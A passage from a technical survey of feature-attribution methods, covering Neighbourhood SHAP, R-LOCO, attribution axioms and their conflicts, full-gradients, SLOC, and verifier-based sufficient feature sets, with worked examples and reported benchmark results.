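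The theorem is narrower than its description suggests. Amoukou and Brunel say that a feature can get a score even if it is irrelevant both locally and globally, but they call a feature "globally important" only if it helps set the sides of a box. By this definition x₃ is globally irrelevant, although the model uses it for half of all inputs. A feature that the model never uses has zero weight in every box and sets no sides, so the formula gives it exactly zero. The theorem also doesn't cover regions with slanted sides, which most ReLU networks have, but the same thing can happen there, as with income in the loan model.

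### Neighbourhood SHAP

Since the trouble comes from distant reference inputs, one remedy is to use nearby ones. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep the Shapley formula but weight each reference input z by its closeness to x:

weight = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The distance D covers only the features that z supplies, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is very large, the method is the same as ordinary SHAP.

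They illustrate it with a model that has two independent features, both from a standard normal distribution:

- f = 2x₂² when x₁ is positive
- f = −x₂² when x₁ is zero or negative

Fix x₂ at 2 and let x₁ be positive, so the output is 8. Ordinary SHAP needs four averages. The average output is 0.5 with neither feature known, 2 with only x₁ known, 2 with only x₂ known, and 8 with both. The score of x₁ is then

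½ × [(2 − 0.5) + (8 − 2)] = 3.75

None of these numbers depends on how far x₁ is above zero. SHAP gives x₁ the same score at 0.1 as at 1, even though a much smaller drop in x₁ would change the output from 8 to −4 at 0.1. The nearby version does depend on the distance. The table uses σ = 0.5.

| x₁ | SHAP, x₁ | SHAP, x₂ | Neighbourhood SHAP, x₁ | Neighbourhood SHAP, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
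| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

With x₁ = 0.1, about 39% of the weighted reference values of x₁ are negative, so the switch matters. With x₁ = 1, only 0.4% are negative, so x₁ hardly matters.

Neighbourhood SHAP also helps with the model of Amoukou and Brunel. At x₆ = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, it lowers the weighted chance of a positive x₆ from 50% to about 9%. The weight on x₃ falls from a third of the weight on x₁ to less than a twentieth.

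On real data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found cases where the sign of a score changes with σ. In one, a model predicted bike rentals for an unusually warm hour, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, since warm weather generally means more rentals, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a small σ gave it a negative one. The data weakly support this change of sign, as the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 overall and −0.08 within 0.05 of that temperature.

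They also tested how well the scores predict a model's output when some features take values from other inputs. In four tests with XGBoost models (boosted decision trees), averaged over 400 runs, scores computed with a small σ predicted outputs in small neighbourhoods significantly better than scores computed with a large σ. The advantage was larger with fewer features, which they attributed to the difficulty of measuring distance meaningfully in many dimensions.

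A third test used a model built to deceive, which predicted reoffending from race alone on inputs that looked real and from an unrelated column on inputs that looked artificial. For ten people, KernelSHAP gave some of the importance to the unrelated column. Neighbourhood SHAP with σ = 0.5 gave none to that column and more to race, because its mixed inputs looked more like real ones.

Neighbourhood SHAP is still complete, but its scores add up to the output minus the average output nearby, rather than the overall average. A customer would learn why she pays more than similar customers, but not why she pays $300 more than the average customer. As σ shrinks, the nearby average approaches f(x) and all the scores go to zero, so Ghalebikesabi and colleagues rescale them before comparing widths. They recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths, which needs no further model calls because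 only the weights change. In regions with little data, narrow widths make the scores unstable.

The scores still don't measure local importance. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's slope times the difference between x_j and its nearby average. If f = x, x has a standard normal distribution and σ = 0.5, that average is 8x/9 and the score is x/9. The score is 0.1 at x = 0.9 and zero at x = 0, although the slope is 1 everywhere. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the feature's value is typical of its neighbourhood.

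For images, *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) drops the strict requirement on the total of the scores and instead encourages the scores in each part of an image to match the model's response to that part.

### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel give up completeness altogether. Their method, R-LOCO, builds on a global measure called LOCO (leave out covariates), which trains a second model without a feature and records how much worse the predictions get. R-LOCO applies it to groups of inputs:

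1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each input in a dataset, record how much worse the prediction is without each feature. This gives a list of d numbers, Δ₁ to Δ_d.
3. Group the inputs whose lists are similar, even if the inputs themselves are not.
4. Assign a new input to the group whose members are closest to it.
5. Report the group's average Δ for each feature as the input's scores.

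In the model with the switch, when x₆ is negative, leaving out x₁ raises the squared error by x₁², which averages ⅓, while leaving out x₃ doesn't change it. The scores for the group with negative x₆ are therefore ⅓ for each of x₁, x₂ and x₆, and exactly zero for x₃ and x₄. Ordinary LOCO averages over both signs of x₆ and gives ⅙ to each of x₁ to x₄.

This works because the inputs are grouped by importance. Grouping them by closeness would let differences in x₁ to x₅ blur the split at x₆ = 0. For features that don't set a region's borders, Amoukou and Brunel prove that the scores don't depend on the weights of other regions if the group lies entirely within one linear region. Because x₆ sets the border, its score depends on both halves of the model, since leaving it out means averaging over them. If some members of a group come from another region, the error is proportional to their share.

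They compared the methods on three artificial models, with 50 runs in all. The first was the model above. The second also had one switch, but used squares and square roots. The third had two switches and multiplied features in pairs. For an input with k active features, they counted how many of those features were among the method's top k, leaving out the switches.

| Method | One switch, linear | One switch, curved | Two switches, products |
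|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the correct groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

In the first model, each inactive feature got 2% of the total importance on average from R-LOCO and 12% from SHAP and LIME. The number of groups made little difference to R-LOCO in that model, where it found 96–98% of the active features with anything from 2 to 20 groups. Grouping by closeness of the inputs reduced the share of active features found from 97% to 89%.

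The SHAP figures are hard to explain. Choosing two of x₁ to x₄ at random would find half of the active features in the first model. Exact Shapley values should do much better, since they give the active features three times the weight of the inactive ones. With x₆ left out of the ranking, the formulas above imply that they would find about 80% of the active features, but the reported figure is 41%. R-LOCO would still be ahead at 80%, but by 17 points instead of 56.

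Amoukou and Brunel also tested XGBoost models on two real datasets by setting the highest- or lowest-ranked features to zero and measuring the change in error. R-LOCO did best on diabetes data. On California housing data, it did best for the top three features, but FDT, another regional method, did slightly better beyond that. Grouping inputs by their SHAP scores instead did no better than plain SHAP on the diabetes data. Setting features to zero is a large change, so these tests don't show how the models respond near each input.

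Most of R-LOCO's computation happens in advance. On the housing data, it took 33.5 seconds to train and 0.03 seconds to explain the test inputs, compared with 20.7 seconds for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. Like DFAX, it needs only a table of inputs and outputs. But its scores describe the newly trained models, which may use different features from the original. If two columns carry the same information, leaving out either one makes no difference, so both score zero even if the original model relies on them.

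R-LOCO also gives every input in a group the same scores, so it can't distinguish a borrower near a threshold from one far away in the same group. The scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output either. For f = x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ otherwise, each feature's leave-out score is the same on both sides, so R-LOCO can't separate the two sides. Adding the signed change in the prediction to each input's list would separate them, but the user would have to look at those signed values to learn that the effect of x₂ reverses.

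The published rule for assigning new inputs to groups also favours groups with few members, because it compares the total distance to each group's members. Using the average distance would avoid this. The ℓ-MCR method of Tohidian and colleagues has no assignment step, but it needs a new search for every input.

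## Conditions on when a feature must or must not receive importance

We can judge an attribution method by rules, or axioms, that its scores should obey for every model. Some rules require a score of zero for a feature that does nothing, while others require a nonzero score for a feature that made a difference. Some of these rules contradict each other, because "does nothing" can mean nothing anywhere or only nothing near x, and a feature can make a difference relative to a distant baseline without making any near x.

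### When a feature must score zero

Few people object to the rule about features that the model ignores completely. Sundararajan and colleagues call it Sensitivity(b). With φ_j(x) for the score of feature j at x, it requires:

if changing x_j alone never changes f, at any input, then φ_j(x) = 0 at every x

Lemhadri and colleagues call the same rule sparsity. In the model f = x₁², for example, a second feature x₂ must score zero because the model doesn't use it. The slope satisfies this rule, since ∂f/∂x₂ is zero everywhere, and so do Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline. LIME can break it if it has few samples. Suppose LIME fits a linear function to the three inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), where the outputs are 0, 1 and 4. The only linear function through all three points is 3x₁ − 2x₂, so x₂ scores −2.

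RbX satisfies sparsity because it estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time. An unused feature therefore has a slope of exactly zero, so none of the polytope's planes limits it and its escape distance is infinite. Lemhadri and colleagues point out that a smoother gradient estimate would lose this guarantee.

Whether SHAP gives importance to a feature the model ignores depends on how it fills in unknown features. Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. If SHAP draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, x₂ scores zero. If it uses the expected output given the known features, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, and each feature gets half of the contribution.

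Amoukou and Brunel allow the second answer. Under their irrelevance principle, a feature must score zero only if it meets two conditions:

if f does not respond to x_j, and X_j is independent of the features that f does respond to, then φ_j(x) = 0

The principle does not specify where f must fail to respond to a feature. If it concerns features that never affect the output, SHAP satisfies it, by the formula in the last section. Their objection to SHAP works only if the principle concerns the linear region around x. But R-LOCO then violates the principle in their model, where x₆ switches the output between x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄. R-LOCO gives x₆ a score even though its weight is zero in both regions. Widening the neighbourhood until it crosses the border between the regions could justify that score, but then x₃ and x₄ matter too.

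### When a feature must not score zero

A method that scores every feature zero would satisfy all the rules so far. Lemhadri and colleagues therefore pair sparsity with "detection power", which requires a nonzero score for every locally relevant feature. They leave the meaning of "locally relevant" to judgement, but accept a nonzero slope at x as sufficient.

Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(a) is exact, but it refers to a baseline x′ instead of a neighbourhood:

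if x and x′ differ only in feature j, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φ_j(x) ≠ 0

They say that completeness implies this rule. It does if the method also gives zero to every feature that equals its baseline value, as Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values do. Other complete methods can break the rule. For example, a method that always assigns the whole difference in output to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature zero even when only the second feature differs from the baseline.

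The plain slope violates Sensitivity(a) when the output saturates. In the last section's example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the output is 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at x = 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so x receives no importance. Sarpong and Commey list raw slopes as satisfying Sensitivity(a), which this example disproves. Sundararajan and colleagues blame the violation for gradient maps that highlight irrelevant parts of an image.

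Zero is correct as a local answer if x can move by less than 1, because the output then stays at 1. If x can move by 1.5, the output can fall to 0.5, so x matters even though the slope is zero. Lemhadri and colleagues criticise slopes on the second ground, that an infinitesimal neighbourhood may be narrower than the one the user cares about. A wider neighbourhood fixes that problem without a baseline. They don't think Integrated Gradients fully fixes it, because that method checks for a response only along one line.

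Saturation distorts the feature ranking most when it affects some features and not others. At a probability of 0.999, a sigmoid output changes only about a thousandth as fast as the score that feeds it, but this shrinks every feature's slope by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking. If one hidden unit saturates, however, the features that act only through that unit drop out of the ranking while the others stay.

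Sensitivity(a) also says nothing about inputs that differ from the baseline in several features. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

which is 1 when exactly one of two on/off features is on. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and at the input (1, 1). Whichever feature switches on first adds 1, and the second takes it away again, so both Shapley values are zero. Integrated Gradients also gives two zeros. Yet switching off either feature at (1, 1) would change the output from 0 to 1. Amoukou and Brunel cite this kind of cancellation as a weakness of SHAP, and favour measures of importance that can't be negative.

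### What a score may depend on

Other rules limit what information may affect a score. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed that a score should not change when someone merely records the data differently. Add a fixed list of numbers m to every input, and change the bias of each first-layer unit from b to b − w · m. Each unit then computes

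w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

which is what it computed before. Their condition, input invariance, requires for such a pair of networks:

if f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x, then φ(x + m, f₂) = φ(x, f₁)

The slope meets this condition but Gradient × Input does not, which is why the loan applicant's score for debt changed from −16 to −1 when the bank recorded debt as the amount above $30,000.

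Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate and gave identical outputs, but Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline each produced different maps for the two networks. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that baseline shifted with the pixels. It failed again when the researchers added a chequered pattern instead of a constant, and the pattern appeared in the map. They also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat. Designing such a shift for Gradient × Input takes only algebra, because one can choose m_j to make slope × (x_j + m_j) equal any desired score wherever the slope isn't zero.

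These results are more a reason to choose baselines carefully than a reason to avoid them. If the user shifts the baseline by m along with the input, x − x′ stays the same and Integrated Gradients passes for any shift.

Srinivas and Fleuret proposed weak dependence, which applies to piecewise-linear models:

for every x in region i, φ(x) is the same list, and it depends only on w_i and b_i

The slope also satisfies weak dependence, since it equals w_i throughout the linear region. Gradient × Input fails even for f = 2x, where it gives 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. SmoothGrad fails because it mixes in the weights of nearby regions. That isn't a flaw if the method is meant to cover a neighbourhood of fixed width, because weak dependence treats the linear region as the neighbourhood, however small or oddly shaped it is.

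The local sensitivity condition lets the user choose the neighbourhood. For a radius δ, it requires:

if changing x_j alone never changes f within distance δ of x, then φ_j(x) = 0

Taimeskhanov and Garreau state a stricter version, in which feature j must score zero at every input in the ball around x, not only at x. The slope satisfies both versions. The largest change in the output when x_j moves by up to δ satisfies only the weaker version, because near the edge of the ball it also depends on inputs outside the ball. SmoothGrad satisfies neither because Gaussian noise is unbounded, but it would satisfy the weaker version if its noise stayed within the ball.

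| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Input invariance, for shifts | Weak dependence | Local sensitivity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gradient × Input | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | if the baseline shifts too | no | no |
| Shapley values, one baseline | yes | yes | if the baseline shifts too | no | no |

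Only the two complete methods satisfy Sensitivity(a), and both fail the last two conditions, as any other complete method would.

### Completeness against the local sensitivity condition

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the conflict with a step function. Let f(x₁, x₂) be 1 when x₁ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Take the baseline (−1, −1), the input (3, 3) and a radius of 1.

1. Within distance 1 of the input, x₁ is at least 2, so the output is 1 throughout.
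2. Neither feature can change the output there, so the local sensitivity condition requires φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.
3. Completeness requires φ₁ + φ₂ = f(3, 3) − f(−1, −1) = 1.

No pair of scores can do both.

The same contradiction arises without a jump in f, for example when f is the ramp min(1, max(0, x₁)), which a small ReLU network can compute. For a larger radius, one can move the input farther away.

Keeping the local condition for a fixed, distant baseline requires giving up Sensitivity(a) as well as completeness. For example, the baseline (−1, 3) differs from the input only in x₁, so Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero φ₁, while the local condition still requires φ₁ to be zero.

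The conflict disappears if the baseline x′ is inside the neighbourhood. A feature with no effect anywhere in the neighbourhood then has a slope of zero all along the line from x′ to x, so Integrated Gradients gives it a score of zero, and the scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′). Single-baseline Shapley values also satisfy both rules, because every mixture of x and x′ is at least as close to x as x′ is. However, each input needs its own baseline, and the scores explain only how the output differs from that of a nearby input.

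### Completeness against weak dependence

The ordinary definition of completeness conflicts with weak dependence. For f = 2x and a baseline of 0, completeness requires x to receive a score of 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but weak dependence requires the same score at both points.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result, because they use a much looser definition of completeness. They call an attribution complete if some fixed formula can recover f(x) from the scores and x. In the version with a baseline, the formula must recover f(x) − f(x′) from the two inputs and their two attributions. The slopes w of a linear model satisfy this version, since f(x) − f(x′) = w · (x − x′).

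Their proof for the version without a baseline counts numbers:

1. In a given region, the model has D weights and one bias, so D + 1 parameters describe it.
2. By weak dependence, the attribution there is a function of those parameters alone. But it contains only D scores.
3. Two different sets of parameters, (w, b) and (w*, b*), must therefore share the same attribution.
4. By completeness, the same scores at the same x must lead to the same output. So w · x + b = w* · x + b* for every x in the region.
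5. Two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same parameters, which contradicts step 3.

The functions 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a slope of 2 but different outputs at every x, so no formula can calculate a function's output from its slope and x alone.

Step 3 requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret leave out. Without it, D scores could encode all D + 1 parameters, because alternating the digits of two numbers packs them into one. Such scores would be useless as an explanation, so the assumption rules out little of value.

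With a baseline, the formula has to recover the difference between the bias in the region of x and the bias in the region of x′. If both inputs are in the same region, or if the network has no biases, that difference is zero and the conflict disappears. For example, the loan applicant and the narrow pass are in the same region, so the slopes of 2 and −0.5 account for the 18 points between them: 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 24 = 18.

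### Full-gradients

Since the slopes leave out the biases, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed scoring the biases too. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, so f(kx) = k f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. To bring the biases back, treat each one as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The same argument then gives

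f(x) = Σ_j x_j × ∂f/∂x_j + Σ_k b_k × ∂f/∂b_k

The full-gradient consists of the D slopes and the terms of the second sum, one for each bias. It satisfies weak dependence because both parts are constant within a linear region, and it allows exact recovery of the output.

The loan model has one bias, the −40 in its second hidden unit. For the applicant, that unit is on and the output falls by 1 for each unit of bias, so the bias contributes −40 × −1 = 40. The slopes times the inputs give 12 − 16 = −4, and adding the bias's 40 gives her score of 36.

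Full-gradients also handle saturation without a baseline. The saturated model can be written as a − max(0, b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so x scores 0, while the biases a and b score 1 and 0. These scores account for the whole output, but someone who asked about x learns only that a constant produced it. Which constant gets the credit depends on how the network is built. The function x − max(0, x − 1) has the same outputs everywhere, but the credit goes to the bias of a hidden unit rather than to one added at the end.

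For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret combined the input and bias scores into one map, called FullGrad. They took the absolute values of the slopes times the inputs, and of the bias scores in each channel of each convolutional layer. They then rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarged it to the size of the image, and added the maps together. FullGrad still has one score per pixel, so by their theorem it can't satisfy both properties. They acknowledge this and describe the map as an approximation.

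FullGrad did best in their 2019 tests. On ImageNet photographs, with a VGG-16 network, they blackened the pixels each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. FullGrad's choices caused the smallest change, ahead of Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They had first tried blackening the highest-ranked pixels, as was usual, but several methods then did no better than random choice, apparently because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's output wherever they are. In a second test, on the small images of CIFAR-100, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from the whole dataset and trained a new classifier. Its accuracy fell most when FullGrad had ranked the pixels.

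FullGrad's results depended heavily on how its maps were processed. It did better without absolute values in a test of which pixels to delete to turn an 8 into a 3, where the signs of the scores matter. But leaving the maps signed and unscaled made it do worse on the two main tests.

FullGrad has not kept its lead. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) compared 13 methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a DenseNet-201 network, and FullGrad came last on all eight measures. It did better on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, where it scored 0.70 against 0.63 for Integrated Gradients.

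### Softening completeness

*Soft Local Completeness* argues that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. It isn't sufficient because one can usually make a map complete by rescaling its scores to the right total, even if every pixel has the same score. It isn't necessary because methods without it, such as Grad-CAM, do well in tests.

The proposed method, SLOC, asks for the right total on many parts of the image at once. It hides random patches behind black and records the response r(m), which is the class probability with only the pixels in m visible, minus the probability for an all-black image. It then adjusts the scores to minimise the average over all masks of

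(1 / 2|m|) × (r(m) − Σ φ_j over the visible pixels)²

where |m| is the number of visible pixels. Two penalties encourage small scores and smooth maps. The bracket is the "completeness gap". If a photograph of an owl gives a response of 0.8 under each of several masks, for example, only the area visible in all of them needs a score, and its scores should add up to 0.8.

The gaps can't always be zero. Suppose an image has two equal patches, and either one is enough for a response of 0.8. Zero gaps would require each patch to score 0.8 and the two scores to sum to 0.8, which is impossible. If the three masks are equally common and there are no penalties, the best compromise is 0.6 for each patch. The scores then sum to 1.2 instead of 0.8, so they lose completeness over the whole image in exchange for being closer to it on the parts.

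In the DenseNet tests, SLOC scored 51.4 on a measure that combines adding the top-ranked pixels and deleting them. The next best method, LTX, which trains a second network to choose masks, scored 46.7, and Integrated Gradients scored 32.9. These tests favour SLOC because they hide parts of the image much as SLOC does when it fits its scores. The FunnyBirds result is better evidence, because the classifier was trained on images that included birds with missing parts. SLOC scored 0.78 there with a ResNet-50 network, and the next best method scored 0.73. SLOC's overlap with the outlines that people drew around objects was 0.56, well below the best method's 0.66.

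"Local" in SLOC's name refers to parts of the image. SLOC's masks can black out large areas, so it measures the model's responses to large changes and doesn't satisfy the local sensitivity condition either.

### Why three axioms lead back to Gradient × Input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau would drop completeness altogether, along with Sensitivity(b). Their reason is that these two rules leave very little freedom once one adds linearity, which requires that the attribution of a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their attributions. The argument starts from simple models:

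1. If f depends on feature j alone, Sensitivity(b) gives every other feature zero. By completeness, feature j then gets the entire difference, f(x) − f(x′).
2. A linear model is a sum of such functions and a constant. By linearity, feature j scores w_j(x_j − x′_j), and the constant adds nothing.
3. A smooth model is a linear function plus a remainder R, by Taylor's theorem. If the expansion is around x itself, linearity gives

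φ(x, f) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

The first term is Gradient × Input, measured from the baseline. What remains is to show that the attribution of R is small. Let all features lie between 0 and 1, and let M be the model's greatest curvature (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives). The remainder is then never larger than Md/2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also assume that changing a model's outputs by at most ε changes its attribution by at most Lε. It follows that

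size of φ(x, R) ≤ L × d × M / 2

If the model is linear, M is zero and all such methods agree exactly.

The bound can be weak with many features. For single-baseline Shapley values, L is at most 2√d, because switching one feature can't change a Shapley value by more than twice the change in the model's outputs. The bound then becomes d^1.5 × M, which for 100 features is 1,000 times the curvature M.

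Integrated Gradients doesn't satisfy the assumption about L. Adding 0.001 × sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001. But at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), it changes the two scores by 0.001k and −0.001k, which grow without limit as k increases. The conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients because, if the curvature is small, the slopes along the line from the baseline to x can't differ much from the slopes at x.

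ReLU networks are a harder case because all their curvature is at the borders between regions, where it is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly, then gradually reducing the smoothing to zero. But M grows without limit as the corners get sharper, so the bound becomes uninformative. In the loan model the gap is real, since slope times distance from the baseline and Integrated Gradients both give income zero, while the Shapley rule gives it 6.3 of the 18 points.

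The result shows that three reasonable axioms nearly determine the feature scores for a gently curved model, but it shows less about sharply bent ones. For gently curved models, complete methods rank features by slope times distance from the baseline, which matches local importance only if the features' limits δ_j are proportional to those distances.

### Keeping only linearity

In place of the axioms, Taimeskhanov and Garreau build attributions from the simplest models they can find. An indicator function is 1 inside some box of inputs and 0 outside it. The user decides how much feature j should score for each such box. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model, so linearity then fixes the scores for all of them, provided that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores. The result is a weighted integral of the model's outputs:

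φ_j(x) = ∫ f(y) dμ_{j,x}(y)

The measure μ_{j,x} sets the weight of each part of the input space in feature j's score, so choosing an attribution method means choosing these weights. For ReLU networks and positive weights, the integral reduces to a sum over linear regions. Each region contributes its total weight times the output of its linear function at the region's centre of mass.

Scoring a feature x_j by its partial dependence violates Sensitivity(b). Partial dependence is the model's average output when x_j is held fixed and the other features vary over all their values. It is a standard way to plot how the average output changes with one feature. For example, if the model is f = x₂ and both features range from 0 to 1, the unused x₁ scores ½, the average output, instead of 0.

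The framework also has room for a local method, if the weights can be negative. Let a be a random input drawn uniformly from a box around x, and set

φ_j(x) = E[(a_j − x_j) × f(a)] / Var(a_j)

This is the C-LIME formula with noise that stays inside the box. Outputs where a_j is above x_j get positive weight, and outputs where it is below get negative weight. If f doesn't depend on feature j in the box, the positive and negative terms cancel and the score is zero. The method therefore satisfies linearity, Sensitivity(b) and, with the box as the neighbourhood, the local sensitivity condition. It satisfies neither completeness nor Sensitivity(a) for a distant baseline, which follows from the conflicts above.

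The score can still miss a feature that matters. For f = x₁² at x₁ = 0, the output rises equally on both sides, so the score is zero. Measuring the largest change in output that x₁ can cause within the box would detect its effect, but that measure isn't linear, because the largest change in a sum of two models can be smaller than the sum of their largest changes.

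## Finding feature sets that keep the output fixed

A sufficient set is a group of features that, when held at their given values, keep the prediction unchanged while the other features vary. A ranking doesn't show how many of the top features are enough to do this. For the refused loan applicant, income alone is a sufficient set.

### Three versions of sufficiency

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort earlier methods by what happens to the features outside the set:

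- In the guaranteed version, which they call robust, the prediction must survive every change to those features within radius r.
- In the baseline version, it must survive when those features take their values from one baseline input.
- In the probabilistic version, it must survive with probability at least 1 − δ when those features take random values from a chosen distribution.

A model with the score 4x₁ + x₂ + x₃ makes a positive decision when the score is above 3. At the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 6. If the features outside a fixed set can each move by up to r, the score is lowest when they all fall by r. The set is sufficient if the score still exceeds 3 in that case.

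| Fixed features | Lowest score at radius 1 | Lowest score at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 5 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 5 | 4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | −2 |

Fixing x₁ alone is enough to keep the output the same at radius 1, but at radius 2 either x₂ or x₃ must be fixed as well. The gradient is (4, 1, 1) throughout, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the gradient alone. Sufficiency also depends on the radius and on how far the score is from the threshold.

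The other versions can give different results from the guaranteed one. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the score is 4, so x₁ is sufficient. With a baseline of (−1, −1, −1), the score is 2, so x₁ is not sufficient. If the free features are uniform between −1 and 3, which is the range at radius 2, the decision changes only when x₂ + x₃ is −1 or less. This has a probability of 1/32, so x₁ is sufficient with a probability of about 97%.

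### Minimal sets and the verifier

All the features together are always sufficient, so a useful set has to be small. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient, and it is smallest if no sufficient set has fewer features. A minimal set may be larger than the smallest one. At radius 0.7, for example, fixing x₂ and x₃ keeps the score at 3.2 or more, but fixing only one of them lets it fall to 2.5. The pair is therefore minimal but not smallest, because x₁ alone is also sufficient and keeps the score at 4.6 or more.

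The standard way to find a minimal set is to use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the prediction.

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the prediction could change if this feature were free too, along with those already freed.
3. If the prediction can't change, free the feature for good. Otherwise keep it fixed.
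4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

This takes one query per feature. The result is minimal because a feature that had to stay fixed when few others were free must also stay fixed when more are free.

The order in which features are tried affects the size of the resulting set. At radius 0.7, trying x₁ first frees it and leaves x₂ and x₃ in the set, while trying it last leaves only x₁. A sensible order therefore starts with the locally least important features, though this doesn't guarantee the smallest set in a general network.

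### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Trying every subset is impractical when there are many features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur's results imply that there is probably no fast method that always works for ReLU networks. They prove that the baseline version of the problem is NP-complete. In this version, checking a proposed set takes one run of the network, but every known method that always finds the smallest set can take exponentially long.

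The guaranteed version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still. Even checking one set is hard, because the verifier has to rule out every possible change to the free features. If each check were instant, the search through the sets would still remain. The probabilistic version is at least as hard as the problems in another class above NP, because each check requires calculating the share of inputs that keep the prediction.

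In the worst case, finding a set within a factor of roughly √d of the smallest size, where d is the number of features, is as hard as finding the smallest set in the guaranteed version of the problem. For 10,000 features, that factor is about 100. These theorems concern the hardest networks, and a search may still do well on the networks people train in practice.

### A faster exact method for additive models

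One way round the problem is to choose a model with a simpler structure. A neural additive model has the form

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each f_j is a small neural network that takes a single feature. Since the features don't interact, each free feature can lower the score by its own fixed amount, and the worst case is the sum of those amounts. For a positive decision, the smallest sufficient set therefore comes from freeing the features with the smallest possible drops first.

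The linear example is an additive model. At radius 0.7, x₁ can lower the score by 2.8 and the other two by 0.7 each, while the margin above the threshold is 3. Freeing x₂ and x₃ can lower the score by 1.4 in total. Freeing x₁ too would raise this to 4.2, more than the margin, so x₁ must stay fixed.

With neural networks, the hard part is finding each drop, because f_j may dip anywhere in its input range. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to check whether f_j stays above a given value throughout that range. Each check halves the interval that must contain the minimum value of f_j, and the search stops when the intervals are narrow enough to put the features in order. These searches can run in parallel, and each involves only one small network. A binary search down the ordered list then finds the smallest set with about log₂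 d queries to the whole model.

They compared this method with the one-feature-at-a-time search on three tables of data, reporting the average number of features in the set and the average time per explanation.

| Dataset | New method | One at a time, in a fixed order | One at a time, ordered by local importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
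| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method's sets are provably the smallest possible. It was much faster on two of the datasets but the slowest of the three methods on FICO HELOC, a table of home equity credit applications. On the Credit dataset, a good ordering alone gave sets of nearly the same size.

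The verifier was essential. Replacing each of its queries with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds, but samples can miss a narrow dip in f_j, and only 31% of the resulting sets on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC were actually sufficient.

The method's main limitation is that it requires an additive model. The loan model isn't additive, because whether more savings raise the score depends on income. For general networks, verifiers don't yet scale to the largest models.

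### Anchors

When the user can only query a model, a sampling method can still look for probabilistic sufficient sets. The best known is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, two years after LIME. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings". Two numbers describe it, both measured over a chosen distribution of inputs:

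- precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as x
- coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

The method builds rules by adding one condition at a time, keeps the most promising ones, and draws more samples when it is still unclear which rule is more precise. Among the rules that reach a target precision, often 95%, it looks for the one with the highest coverage.

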